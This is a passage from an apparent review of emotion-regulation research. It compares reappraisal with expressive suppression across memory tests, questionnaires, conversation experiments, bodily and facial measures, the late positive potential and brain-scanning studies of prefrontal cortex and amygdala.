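Goldin and colleagues designed their scanning experiment partly to test the model's claim about timing. Prefrontal activity increased in the first 4.5 seconds of the film when the women reappraised, and between 10.5 and 15 seconds when they suppressed. Reappraisal also reduced activity in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, while suppression increased activity in both. These results fit the theory well, since reappraisal seemed to act early and calm the response, while suppression seemed to act late and let it continue.

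The study also tested only 17 women, and the late activity has another possible explanation. A woman has little reaction to hide until the film upsets her, so her effort may grow with the emotion. Suppression would then look late even if she had been trying from the start.

In *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial*, Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022) tracked activity in 11 brain regions throughout each trial, as participants viewed or reappraised unpleasant pictures and then rated their feelings. Reappraisal reduced amygdala activity only late in the trial, after the picture had left the screen. Blood oxygen lags several seconds behind nerve cell activity, so neither experiment can time these processes precisely. Still, if reappraisal stopped an emotion before it developed, the amygdala response should have been weaker early on.

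### Does hiding an emotion impair memory?

The model also predicts that suppression will interfere with memory, because someone who keeps monitoring her face has less attention for what is happening around her. Jane Richards and Gross tested this in 2000. *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes* (Gross and John, 2003) describes experiments of this kind, in which participants saw slides of people and learned names or facts about them while regulating their emotions. Suppression reduced how much of the information they later remembered, but reappraisal did not, which suggested that reappraisal takes less mental effort.

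Greenaway and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures while hearing words through headphones, then tried to recognize the pictures and words. The researchers tested two forms of reappraisal. The scores below include everyone they tested. The main analysis excluded some people under rules set in advance and led to the same conclusions.

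| Pictures and form of reappraisal | Image memory: control / reappraisal / suppression | Word memory: control / reappraisal / suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, reinterpreted as less bad | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Pleasant, reinterpreted as worse | 0.53 / 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.73 / 0.74 |
| Unpleasant, with distancing | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Pleasant, with distancing | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.72 |

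Suppression did not reliably reduce memory for images compared with the control group in any experiment. The only reliable difference was between suppression and reappraisal when people reinterpreted pleasant pictures more negatively, with a published effect size of 0.09.

Suppression reliably reduced memory for words in the two experiments with unpleasant pictures, with effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.10. But in the first of these, reappraisal reduced it by the same amount. In the experiments with pleasant pictures, neither strategy reliably affected memory for words.

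Suppressors scored slightly below the control group in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. Suppression may well impair memory, then, but the average difference was only about 0.02 on the recognition score. On memory for words, which the early research had singled out, reappraisers fell below the control group by nearly as much on average. These results therefore give little reason to think that one strategy takes much more mental effort than the other.

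Suppression could impair memory more during conversation. The woman who smiles at her flatmate has to listen and think of a reply while hiding her feelings, whereas people looking at pictures only have to hide theirs from an imagined onlooker. The large experiments didn't test conversation, but they make it unlikely that keeping a straight face alone causes a noticeable loss of memory.

### What people report about their habits

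Experiments last minutes, so they can't show what happens to people who hide their emotions for years. To study habits, Gross and John developed the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire. Six of its statements are about reappraisal, such as managing emotions by thinking differently about what is happening, and four are about suppression, such as "I keep my emotions to myself". People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

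The questionnaire works well by the usual technical standards. In four samples totalling 1,483 students, the two sets of statements formed separate scales, and students who often reappraised were no more or less likely than others to suppress (the average correlation between the scales was −0.01). Scores were fairly stable over three months, with a correlation of 0.69 for both scales. Men scored about half a standard deviation higher than women on suppression, but the sexes didn't differ on reappraisal.

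However, the scales may not measure exactly what their names suggest. Two of the reappraisal statements are about changing "what I'm thinking about", which describes distraction at least as well as reappraisal. And a quiet person might agree that she keeps her emotions to herself even if she never makes an effort to hide them.

Gross and John found that people who reported more reappraisal also reported more positive emotion, less negative emotion and greater well-being. People who reported more suppression reported the opposite, along with more distant relationships. They also tended to feel that they presented a false self to others (standardized coefficient 0.47) and to be less extraverted (−0.41). For 49 of the students, three friends each rated how the student expressed emotion, so this part of the research didn't rely only on self-reports.

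Gross and John say that these correlational studies don't address causal claims, so the studies don't show that suppression makes people unhappy. The unhappiness may come first. Suppose two women each hide half of their upsets. One has ten upsetting moments a week and hides five, while the other has two and hides one. The first will probably remember herself as someone who hides a lot, and she will report more distress, even if hiding her feelings has done her no harm.

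Her circumstances could also cause both. People tend to hide their emotions more from those they aren't close to, so someone with few close friends may suppress more and be lonelier for the same reason. An introverted person may express little and report fewer exciting pleasures without one causing the other. And when the same person answers every question, a bad mood that day can make all of her answers more negative.

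A habit score also reveals little about what happens when someone hides an emotion. The thesis *To Suppress or Not to Suppress* found that people's success at hiding an emotion depended on their effort, which depended on how strong the emotion was. These relationships were the same in people with high and low habitual suppression. A high score may therefore mean only that someone suppresses emotions more often, without doing it differently or having worse effects each time. Habit questionnaires are also poor predictors of how people perform in laboratory tasks.

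To show that habitually hiding feelings causes harm, researchers would need to change the habit, for example by randomly assigning some people to hide their feelings less for several months and checking whether their well-being improved. Repeated reports over many days would be weaker evidence, but they could show whether increases in suppression come before or after people feel worse.

### Effects on other people

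Gross and John describe a 2003 experiment by Emily Butler and colleagues on how suppression affects a conversation. Pairs of strangers watched an upsetting film and then discussed it. The researchers had secretly asked one person in some pairs to suppress and one person in others to reappraise. The partners of suppressors had larger increases in blood pressure than the partners of reappraisers.

Showing less negative emotion doesn't fully explain the strain, because reappraisers do this too. A Penn State textbook chapter on emotion regulation describes conversation research in which both suppressors and reappraisers spent less time expressing negative emotion than control participants did. The suppressors' partners also expressed less negative emotion, but the reappraisers' partners still expressed theirs. Someone concentrating on controlling her expression may fail to nod, smile or respond,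 and the other person may stop confiding in her.

Reappraisal can cause social problems too. Gross pointed out in 1998 that an angry expression shows people that they have given offence, so they can apologize. If the woman with the phone persuades herself that her friend is busy, her friend may never learn that the silence hurt. Hiding the hurt would have the same result, but the woman would still know there was something to discuss.

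Culture may change these effects. Butler, Tiane Lee and Gross reported in 2007 that suppression made Americans with Western European values less responsive in conversation and led their partners to see them more negatively. The harm was smaller when people with more Asian values suppressed their emotions, because they remained more responsive. This suggests that people who grow up hiding emotions out of courtesy may learn to do it while still paying attention to the other person.

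The evidence on whether suppression changes what people feel is less consistent. *Trait self-consciousness predicts amygdala activation and its functional brain connectivity* cites earlier work in which suppression reduced immediate emotion as effectively as reappraisal in East Asian samples. But 55% of the students in Gross's 1998 experiment were Asian American, and the students who suppressed their emotions reported no clear relief. Gross and John found that European American students suppressed less than students from ethnic minorities, yet the links between suppression and their other measures didn't vary consistently with ethnicity. Ethnicity is only a rough guide to what someone learned about showing emotion, so these American samples can't establish how suppression affects feeling in East Asia.

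### Which differences hold up

| | Reappraisal | Expressive suppression | Strength of the evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Usually lowers negative feeling | Often lowers it too, but by less; also weakens positive feeling | Fairly strong that reappraisal helps more, weak that suppression doesn't help at all |
| Expression | Reduces visible emotion | Reduces it somewhat more | Moderate; both clearly reduce it |
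| Bodily effort | Some arousal in preparation, little extra during the film | Extra sympathetic arousal while hiding several kinds of emotion | Moderate, mostly from small experiments |
| Memory | Little or no cost | A very small cost, mainly for words | Weak |
| Social effects | Less strain on a conversation partner | More strain on a partner, perhaps depending on culture | Moderate for short conversations, weak for lasting harm |

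## What does reframing change in the face, the body and brain waves?

To avoid relying on ratings alone, some researchers record facial muscle activity, sweat, heartbeats, pupil size and brain waves while people reappraise. Most of these are harder to change on purpose than a rating, but each responds to things other than emotion.

| Measure | What it records | How emotion usually changes it | What else changes it |
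|---|---|---|---|
| Frown muscle | Electrical activity in the muscle that draws the brows together | Rises with unpleasant pictures, falls with pleasant ones | Concentrating, or frowning and relaxing on purpose |
| Startle blink | How hard a person blinks at a sudden loud noise | Stronger during unpleasant pictures, weaker during pleasant ones | Attention, and getting used to the noise |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin carries a tiny current, which depends on sweat | Rises with arousal, pleasant or unpleasant | Effort, movement, room temperature |
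| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Often slows briefly at an unpleasant picture, speeds up under stress | Moving, speaking, breathing |
| Pupil width | The diameter of the pupil | Widens with arousal, pleasant or unpleasant | Light and mental effort |
| Late positive potential (LPP) | A slow shift in voltage at the scalp | Larger for emotional pictures, pleasant or unpleasant | Attention, or having a second task to do |

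Sweat, pupil width and the LPP respond to excitement as well as to distress, so researchers can't tell from them alone whether someone feels better or worse. The frown muscle and the startle blink are better for telling these apart, because pleasant and unpleasant pictures change them in opposite directions.

### Heart, sweat and pupils

Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, gathered 78 studies in which healthy adults tried to weaken negative emotions. Webb and colleagues had earlier averaged all bodily measures, which can hide opposite changes in different parts of the body. Zaehringer's team instead ran 23 separate meta-analyses, one for each pairing of strategy and measure with at least five samples.

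The table gives the main results. A negative d means the measure was lower than in the control condition, and the number of samples is in brackets. A dagger marks averages that differ reliably from zero. "Suppression" here includes hiding an expression and trying to hold back a feeling or a thought.

| Measure | Reappraisal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Frown muscle | −0.32† (9) | Too few studies |
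| Heart rate | −0.09† (28) | −0.09 (29) |
| Skin conductance level | −0.07 (26) | 0.11 (31) |
| Pupil width | 0.14 (8) | Too few studies |
| Finger temperature | 0.16 (8) | −0.33† (10) |
| Strength of the finger pulse | −0.02 (8) | −0.11 (9) |
| Depth of breathing | −0.10 (8) | −0.29† (9) |
| Average blood pressure | Too few studies | −0.34† (6) |

On average, reappraisal hardly changed heart rate or sweating. The effect on heart rate was d = 0.09, which is about one beat per minute if heart rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute. The true effect may be even smaller, because small and large studies differed in a way that can arise when disappointing results go unpublished.

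Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. In one sample, people who reappraised films had much lower skin conductance than the control group (−0.87). In another, women who reappraised a sad film had much higher skin conductance (1.13). Zaehringer and colleagues estimate that about 71% of the variation between samples reflects real differences between studies. The studies differed in method. Some researchers took a baseline before the picture, others took it after the instruction, and some reported none. Participants reappraised for between four seconds and 15 minutes.

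Pupils widened during reappraisal in seven of the eight samples, although they should narrow if reappraisal calms people. The researchers who found narrower pupils took them as a sign of weaker emotion, while others took wider pupils as a sign of the effort that successful reappraisal requires. If both results count as success, pupil width can't test whether reappraisal worked, and researchers would need to vary effort separately.

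The pooled results also weaken the claim that hiding an emotion puts extra strain on the body. The effect on finger pulse was about 0.6 standard deviations in Gross's experiment, but it averages only 0.11 across nine samples and could be due to chance. People who hid their emotions got colder fingers, a sign of more sympathetic activity, but their blood pressure and depth of breathing fell, which suggests less sympathetic activity.

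Among those nine samples, finger pulse weakened in all five that compared separate groups and strengthened in all four that tested the same people in both conditions. The same five studies also gave their control groups no instruction, while the other four told people to respond naturally, so we can't tell which difference in design matters. Zaehringer and colleagues suggest that people who hear "respond naturally" may pay more attention to their feelings, which could arouse them and make suppressors look calm by comparison.

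### Reinterpreting one's own arousal

Reframing isn't always meant to calm the body. In arousal reappraisal, people reinterpret their physical reaction without trying to reduce it. Before a speech, for example, a student might tell herself that her pounding heart is preparing her to do well. Because she isn't trying to slow her heart, an unchanged heart rate would be weak evidence of whether she had succeeded.

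Measuring blood vessels may be more informative. Zaehringer and colleagues cite experiments by Jamieson, Peters and their collaborators that found medium to large changes in total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the vessels resist blood flow. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were too few of these experiments to pool and they come from an overlapping group of researchers. Heart rate showed no consistent change in the five samples in which people reappraised during stressful tasks, with effects from −0.15 to 0.29.

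### The frown muscle and the startle blink

Reappraisal had its clearest effect on the frown muscle, whose activity fell in eight of the nine samples. Zaehringer and colleagues call the average effect size of 0.32 medium, though by the usual convention it lies between small and medium.

The average reduction in the startle blink was larger, at 0.62 across five samples. But participants in those studies could weaken their emotions in whatever way worked best for them, so some may have reduced the blink without reappraising. The result is evidence that people can reduce the blink when they try to feel less.

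One of the five samples comes from Jackson, Malmstadt and colleagues (2000), in *Suppression and enhancement of emotional responses to unpleasant pictures*. They showed 48 students unpleasant pictures for eight seconds each. Halfway through each picture, a recorded voice told them to "suppress", "enhance" or "maintain" their emotion. "Suppress" here meant feeling the emotion less, not hiding it. Blinks and frown activity both fell when students tried to feel less and rose when they tried to feel more.

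As with ratings, the opposite instructions help to separate emotion from effort, which should have changed the blink in the same direction both times.

This test doesn't rule out deliberate control. Jackson and colleagues promised $50 to the students whose bodies responded best to the instructions, and anyone can frown or relax their brow on purpose. The blink is harder to control, because it starts within a fraction of a second after a noise whose exact timing people can't predict.

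In *Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Affect*, Ray, McRae and colleagues asked people to use reappraisal specifically, in opposite directions, and recorded ratings, frowns and blinks together. Fifty-three women saw 81 unpleasant and 81 neutral pictures, each preceded by the word "increase", "aware" or "decrease" for three seconds. "Increase" meant interpreting the picture as worse, for instance by thinking that a harmless object could serve as a weapon. "Decrease" meant finding a milder interpretation, for instance that help was on the way. "Aware" meant responding naturally.

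Each picture stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and on most trials a burst of noise came three or seven seconds after it appeared. The women then rated how negative they felt, from 0 to 7. At the end, they went through the pictures again and rated how much effort each had taken.

Ratings of negative feeling changed in the instructed direction for both neutral and unpleasant pictures. The muscle measures below combine both kinds of picture and are in standard-deviation units.

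| | Increase | Aware | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frown muscle | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Startle blink | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Effort, unpleasant pictures (0–7) | 2.46 | 2.39 | 3.67 |
| Effort, neutral pictures (0–7) | 3.56 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

Frown muscle activity changed as expected in both directions. The effort ratings make this result more convincing, because people also frown when they concentrate. With unpleasant pictures, the women reported the most effort when trying to feel less, yet they frowned less.

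The startle blink grew when the women reinterpreted the pictures as worse but did not shrink when they reinterpreted them as milder. Ray and colleagues suspect that the comparison condition matters. Earlier studies had told control participants to "maintain" their emotion, which may have led them to prolong it and made anyone trying to feel less look successful. Four of the five samples in the pooled startle result used that instruction. In the fifth, which did not, blinks still fell by 0.47 standard deviations, so the wording probably doesn't explain everything. Ray and colleagues also suggest that the women may have got used to the noise, or that the effort of decreasing an emotion may have offset the calming effect of reappraisal.

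Frowns can also show how quickly reframing works. In *Temporal dynamics of negative emotion regulation* (Kreibig and Gross, 2025), people looked at an unpleasant picture for eight seconds, then followed an instruction for another eight. Some kept looking. Others gave the picture a neutral meaning, and after 1.5 seconds they frowned less than those who kept looking, with no change in smile muscle activity. When people gave the picture a positive meaning, frowning dropped after one second and smiling increased after 3.5 seconds. The unpleasant feeling seems to ease before a pleasant one follows.

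Kreibig and Gross (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation*, ran the same procedure with pleasant pictures. Giving the pictures either a neutral or a negative meaning reduced smiling, but only the negative meaning increased frowning. Effort doesn't easily explain this difference, since both groups had to think of a new meaning.

The first changes appear within about a second, though, which is little time to take in an instruction and reinterpret a picture. Part of the early drop in frowning may come from people shifting their attention from the picture to the task, before they have reframed anything.

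Frown muscle activity is most reliable as evidence of the direction of an emotional change when people have no reason to control their expressions, because someone hiding distress will also relax her brow.

### How a brain wave became a marker

Researchers record the LPP with electrodes on the scalp, averaging many trials aligned to the moment the picture appears. The wave begins about 300 milliseconds later, over the top and back of the head. People can't easily produce it on purpose, so it appealed to researchers who distrusted ratings.

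In 2006 Greg Hajcak and a colleague in Amsterdam showed 14 people unpleasant pictures twice. Before the second showing, participants read an on-screen instruction either to attend to the picture or to reappraise it, but got no new information about the picture itself. To reappraise a bloody crime scene, they might see it as the place where detectives had solved a murder. The LPP averaged 6.40 microvolts when people attended and 3.56 when they reappraised. Their ratings of emotional intensity also fell, from 2.90 to 1.75 on a four-point scale.

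The two waves separated about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. This seemed to show that reappraisal changes a very early response, but the participants had already seen the picture and been given five seconds to prepare. Those whose LPP fell more also tended to report a larger drop in feeling (r = 0.46). With 14 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to pass the usual two-sided test, so this was weak support for using the LPP to measure how well reappraisal worked.

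Many later studies also found a smaller LPP during reappraisal. *Emotion regulation or dual task* recounts that the LPP became the main electrical evidence that people can control their emotions at will, and that some researchers proposed it as a biomarker of successful regulation.

The LPP could also shrink during reappraisal because the task takes more mental work. A person who is reappraising must invent a new story while looking at the picture, rather than just look. The LPP is sensitive to attention, and it shrinks when people have to hold something in memory, even if nobody asks them to regulate their emotions. Hajcak, Moser and Simons, in *Attending to Affect*, found that it also shrinks when people judge something other than the emotional content of a picture.

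In *Intentional modulation of emotional responding to unpleasant pictures* (2006), Moser, Hajcak and colleagues had already tried to rule out the possibility that regulating emotion lowers the LPP simply by drawing attention away from the picture. They reasoned that if it did, trying to feel more should lower the LPP as much as trying to feel less. In 17 people, the LPP averaged 9.67 microvolts during viewing, 5.17 when they tried to feel less and 9.01 when they tried to feel more. Only trying to feel less lowered it reliably, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

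Moser and colleagues' conclusion depends on making an unpleasant picture feel worse taking about as much effort as making it feel milder, but they did not measure effort. In the experiment by Ray and colleagues, making the picture feel worse took hardly more effort than responding naturally (2.46 against 2.39), while making it feel milder took much more (3.67). If effort differed in the same way in Moser and colleagues' experiment, cognitive load alone could produce the pattern they found.

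### When "more" and "less" lower the same wave

*Emotion regulation or dual task*, a preprint of April 2026, repeats the test with 107 daily smokers recruited for tobacco research, and adds pleasant pictures. Participants saw each picture for one second, read an instruction for 4.5 seconds, and saw the picture again for two seconds. The instruction was either to view the picture or to use reappraisal to "enhance" or "suppress" their emotion. As in the older studies, "suppress" meant weakening the emotion, not hiding it.

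The two explanations make different predictions for only one of the instructions:

| Instruction | LPP if it follows emotion | LPP if it follows cognitive load | LPP in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel less | Smaller than in viewing | Smaller than in viewing | Smaller |
| Feel more | Larger than in viewing | Smaller than in viewing | Smaller |

People's ratings changed in the direction the researchers had asked for. For unpleasant pictures, intensity ratings averaged 5.38 when people tried to feel more, 5.10 when they simply viewed the pictures and 4.79 when they tried to feel less. But the late positive potential (LPP) shrank by about a quarter of a standard deviation under both instructions. It also shrank under both with pleasant pictures, although the reduction from trying to feel less could be due to chance.

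The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about nine times more likely if the two instructions had the same effect on the LPP than if they had different effects. They were about 25 times more likely if regulating in either direction changed the LPP than if it didn't.

The team also looked for a difference elsewhere on the scalp by training a statistical classifier on data from all 129 electrodes. It distinguished emotional from neutral pictures 75% of the time, but it distinguished attempts to feel more from attempts to feel less only 55% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. People who reported larger changes in feeling also did not show larger changes in the LPP (r = 0.06).

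A little arithmetic shows how far this is from the result of 2006. Suppose that load lowers the wave by L under both instructions, and that emotion moves it by E in the instructed direction:

LPP when feeling less = viewing − L − E

LPP when feeling more = viewing − L + E

The averages from Moser and colleagues give an L of 2.58 microvolts and an E of 1.92, while those from 2026 give an L of about 0.45 and an E of almost exactly zero. The two laboratories recorded the wave differently, so the sizes aren't comparable. The larger 2026 experiment shows no emotional effect, though its sample is too small to exclude one below about 0.2 standard deviations.

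These results are a serious problem for using a smaller LPP as proof of reappraisal, but they don't show that people's feelings stayed the same. The ratings may have been accurate and the LPP insensitive to the change, or participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers expected.

### Evidence that load isn't the whole story

In *Deconstructing Reappraisal*, Foti and Hajcak played 26 people a short description before each picture and asked them only to look. Unpleasant pictures produced a smaller late positive potential (LPP) after a milder description than after a harsher one, and people rated them as less unpleasant and less arousing. Because nobody had an extra task, cognitive load can't explain the smaller LPP.

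So a change in meaning can alter the LPP. But every unpleasant picture in the experiment came with a description, so the harsh descriptions may have enlarged the wave without the mild ones shrinking it. Even if mild descriptions do shrink it, the reduction seen when people must invent their own reappraisals could still come mostly from the work of inventing them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable regulation effects of implementation intention-based reappraisal on negative emotions*, tried to remove that work with if-then plans. People decide in advance how they will interpret a certain kind of picture, so that the new interpretation comes to mind automatically. People who used these plans for bloody pictures had a smaller LPP than a control group on the first day, three days later and a week later. If the plans add no load, as Li and colleagues say, this result counts against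 the idea that load alone explains the smaller LPP.

In *High working memory load impairs reappraisal but facilitates distraction*, Adamczyk, Wyczesany and van Peer recorded the LPP in two experiments with 30 people each. Holding a lot in memory made reappraisal less effective and distraction more effective. This suggests that the two strategies don't both lower the LPP only by using up attention, because the added load should then have affected them in much the same way.

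Timing may also matter. In *Is reappraisal always effective in modifying emotional reactions in females?*, the wave was lower when women tried to feel less, if they knew the instruction before the picture appeared. It was higher when they tried to feel more, if the instruction came half a second into the picture. A load explanation doesn't predict that increase. But the two effects appeared under different timings, and the brain waves didn't match the women's behavioural results, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

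The reduction in that experiment lasted from 0.7 to 2.1 seconds after the picture appeared. The 2026 team measured the LPP between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds and ran its classifier on the first second, so it could have missed a later effect. Its instructions may have contributed too. The team suggested that people could strengthen an emotion by focusing on a specific feature of the picture, which might shrink the LPP by drawing attention away from the rest.

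Results from other laboratories differ even in the direction of the basic effect. *Neural characteristics of cognitive reappraisal success and failure* describes some studies in which reappraisal lowered the LPP, some in which it raised it and some in which it made no difference. It attributes the increases to effort, whereas the 2026 preprint attributes the decreases to effort. Reconciling these explanations would require an account of when effort raises the LPP and when it lowers it.

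Researchers could test this by giving the comparison group equal work. One group would invent a milder story for each unpleasant picture, and another would invent a story just as bad as the original. Everyone would rate their effort after each picture. If the LPP fell further with the milder stories at the same level of effort, the extra drop would be hard to explain by load.

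## What happens in the brain during reappraisal?

Scalp recordings give little idea of where in the brain a signal comes from, so researchers use brain scanners to find out where reappraisal acts. For about 20 years, the usual account has been that the front of the brain reduces activity in the amygdala. Larger studies confirm that parts of the prefrontal cortex become more active when people reappraise, but their results differ on whether the amygdala becomes less active.

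### What a scanner measures

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind nerve cell activity. The signal usually peaks five or six seconds after the event that caused it, and by then a person may have seen a picture, reacted to it and started to rethink it.

Researchers divide the brain into small blocks called voxels, often two or three millimetres across, and estimate the signal in each. A single reading means little, so they compare conditions in the same people. The difference in signal between viewing unpleasant pictures and viewing neutral ones shows how the brain responds as an emotion arises. The difference between reappraising unpleasant pictures and only viewing them shows what reappraisal changes. These differences are small. In Pierce and colleagues' experiment, the clearest change in the amygdala was about 0.05% of the average signal.

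Such comparisons don't show which region acts on which. If prefrontal activity rises while amygdala activity falls, the prefrontal cortex may be calming the amygdala, or the person may be concentrating hard on a less emotional part of the picture.

### The prefrontal account

In a 2002 experiment, Ochsner and colleagues scanned 15 women and found that reappraisal raised activity in the outer and inner parts of the prefrontal cortex and lowered it in the amygdala. Ochsner (2007) describes reappraisal as a form of cognitive control. On this view, people manage their emotions with the same abilities they use to keep a phone number in mind or stop themselves from acting out of habit.

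*The VLPFC-Engaged Voluntary Emotion Regulation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how two prefrontal regions may divide the task of reappraisal. The dorsolateral part, high on the outer side, keeps several interpretations in mind. The ventrolateral part, lower down, selects the one that suits the person's goal and suppresses the others. The woman with the phone would use the dorsolateral part to consider both "she doesn't like me" and "she is busy", and the ventrolateral part to settle on "she is busy". Her amygdala should then respond less to the silence.

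Buhle and colleagues pooled 48 scanning studies in 2014 and found that reappraisal raised activity in prefrontal and parietal regions associated with control, and in the side of the temporal lobe, which helps people understand meaning. It lowered activity in the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Carvalho (2026), in *Emotion Regulation and Brain Mechanisms*, still calls prefrontal control of the amygdala the dominant model.

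This kind of meta-analysis usually combines the locations where studies report a change, not the size of the change. It can therefore show that many studies report a fall in amygdala activity, but not how large the fall is. The studies were also small. Pierce and colleagues note that the largest in Buhle's meta-analysis had 42 participants.

### Sorting regions by two responses

Ke Bo, Tor Wager and colleagues published a much larger test in 2024. Their university, Dartmouth (2024), reports that they reanalysed two sets of brain scans, from 182 and 176 people, that Peter Gianaros had collected at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants saw unpleasant pictures, such as bloody scenes and frightening animals, and tried to think about the pictures in ways that made them less upsetting.

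The team wanted to find both the regions that reappraisal changes and those it doesn't. An ordinary significance test can't identify a region that stays the same, because a non-significant result may only mean the study was too small. A Bayes factor can, because it compares the two possibilities directly. A value of 10 means the data are ten times likelier if there is a change, and 1/10 means they are ten times likelier if there is none. A value near 1 means the data fit both possibilities about equally well. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with cut-offs of 5 and 1/5.

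Strong evidence of no change requires a fairly large sample. Suppose a researcher assumes that the effect size of any change is spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the measured change is exactly zero, the data favour "no change" by a factor of √(1 + 0.49n), where n is the number of people. That factor is 2.9 for 15 people, 4.6 for 42 and 9.5 for 182. Under this assumption, even the largest study in Buhle's collection could not have reached a cut-off of 5.

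Bo's team calculated one Bayes factor for the response to unpleasant pictures and another for the effect of reappraisal, then sorted regions by the combination. They found four systems:

| Main regions | Unpleasant pictures, compared with neutral ones | Reappraising, compared with viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead | No change | More active |
| Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, and the insula | More active | More active |
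| Amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray, all deep in the brain | More active | No change |
| Parts of the cortex towards the back of the brain | More active | Less active |

The anterior prefrontal system was the only one that responded to reappraisal but not to the pictures. Dartmouth describes these regions as important for abstract thought and for imagining the distant future, which would help a person think, for example, "in a year I will hardly remember this".

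The frontal, parietal and insular system became more active both when people reacted and when they reappraised, so Bo's team thinks it handles appraisal in general. Researchers dispute whether having an emotion and regulating it are separate processes. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, also found the usual control regions active in both. In five studies with 336 people, a team that included Philippe Goldin and James Gross found no support for separate regions for reacting and regulating, according to an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. Bo's results suggest that the two are only partly separate in the brain.

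The amygdala result is the strongest evidence against the standard account. The amygdala responded to unpleasant pictures, and it responded about as much when people reappraised them. Bo and Wager's 2026 paper again found lower ratings without a reliable change in amygdala response.

The results indicate that people can report feeling better while their amygdala responds as before. Bo concludes that the cortex, not the amygdala, generates people's emotional responses, but this goes further than the evidence because the amygdala may still have helped produce the original feeling. The fall in activity towards the back of the brain could reflect a change in meaning or in where people look, since parts of that area process what people see.

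Bo's team also compared its maps with maps of chemical receptors from 36 other studies. Regions involved in regulation were especially rich in receptors for cannabinoids, opioids and serotonin. Wager suggests that drugs acting on these receptors may affect people's ability to regulate themselves. The overlap is a reason to test that idea but doesn't confirm it, because the maps came from different groups of people.

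### Why the amygdala results differ

Researchers may get different answers because they measure at different moments. In the experiment by Pierce and colleagues, 79 participants saw each picture for seven seconds and then had four seconds to rate how bad they felt. Reappraisal lowered their average rating from 3.79 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. The researchers compared brain activity in two periods, allowing for the delay in blood flow. The table shows brain activity during reappraisal minus activity during viewing, as a percentage of the average signal. A dagger marks reliable differences.

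| Region | While the picture was on the screen | Around the time of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Left amygdala | 0.032 | −0.051† |
| Right amygdala | 0.014 | −0.035 |
| Left inferior frontal gyrus (ventrolateral) | 0.084† | 0.006 |
| Left middle frontal gyrus (dorsolateral) | 0.019 | 0.087† |
| Inner part of the superior frontal gyrus | 0.051† | 0.044† |

If anything, the amygdala was slightly more active at first when people reappraised. Pierce and colleagues suggest that people have to examine an upsetting picture closely to find a milder interpretation, so the amygdala may become less active only after they find one. A study that averages over the viewing period could miss this change. The delay might also help explain Ochsner's early result, since the women in that study looked at each picture for four seconds before they started to reappraise.

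However, the rating screen always came straight after the picture, so the late fall could be a slow effect of reappraising, a response to the picture's disappearance, or part of giving a rating. People also took longer to rate their feelings after reappraising (1.53 seconds against 1.25), so the rating process wasn't quite the same in the two conditions. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the gap between picture and rating.

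The effect on the amygdala may also depend on the form of reappraisal. Pierce and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Denise Dörfel and colleagues in which distancing, distraction and expressive suppression all reduced amygdala activity, while reinterpretation did not. Participants in Bo's data came up with new thoughts about the pictures, which sounds closer to reinterpretation, so the lack of a fall in their amygdala activity is consistent with Dörfel's result. The source of the emotion may also change the effect. In another experiment that Pierce and colleagues describe, reappraisal lowered amygdala activity when people had read an upsetting sentence but raised it when they had seen an emotional face. A new interpretation may work better on emotions that came from words.

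*Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli* (Messina, Bianco and colleagues, 2015) compared the two main forms of reappraisal, reinterpretation and distancing, across 21 studies. Reinterpretation mostly engaged control regions. Distancing mostly engaged parietal and temporal regions that store and use meaning, with no reliable cluster in the control regions. This suggests that the standard account may describe reinterpretation better than distancing. But the comparison used only eight studies of reinterpretation and seven of distancing, and the classification was rough: one study classed as reinterpretation had asked people to imagine scenes as physically farther away.

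Control instructions also varied across the studies that Messina and colleagues collected, and in some the instruction was to maintain the feeling for the whole block. As with the startle blink, that instruction could make reappraisal look more calming than it is. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in *Effect of lithium administration on brain activity under an emotion regulation paradigm*, healthy people had higher amygdala activity when they reappraised than when they maintained their feelings, although they reported feeling less negative.

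Small samples add to the confusion. The studies collected by Messina and colleagues averaged about 21 participants. The late fall in left amygdala activity had an effect size of 0.41, measured against how much the change varied between people. A study of 21 people would detect an effect of that size only about 40% of the time, and would tend to overestimate it when it did. But chance in small studies can't explain why Bo's team found positive evidence of no change, because their study had 182 people and would very likely have detected an effect of 0.41. If both results are right, the experiments must have differed in a way that affects the amygdala, most likely in timing or the form of reappraisal.

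### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Researchers can change prefrontal activity with magnetic stimulation. They hold a coil against the head and send brief magnetic pulses through the skull, which alter how easily the nerve cells underneath fire. Carvalho counts the experiment by He and colleagues among the clearest causal evidence for the prefrontal account.

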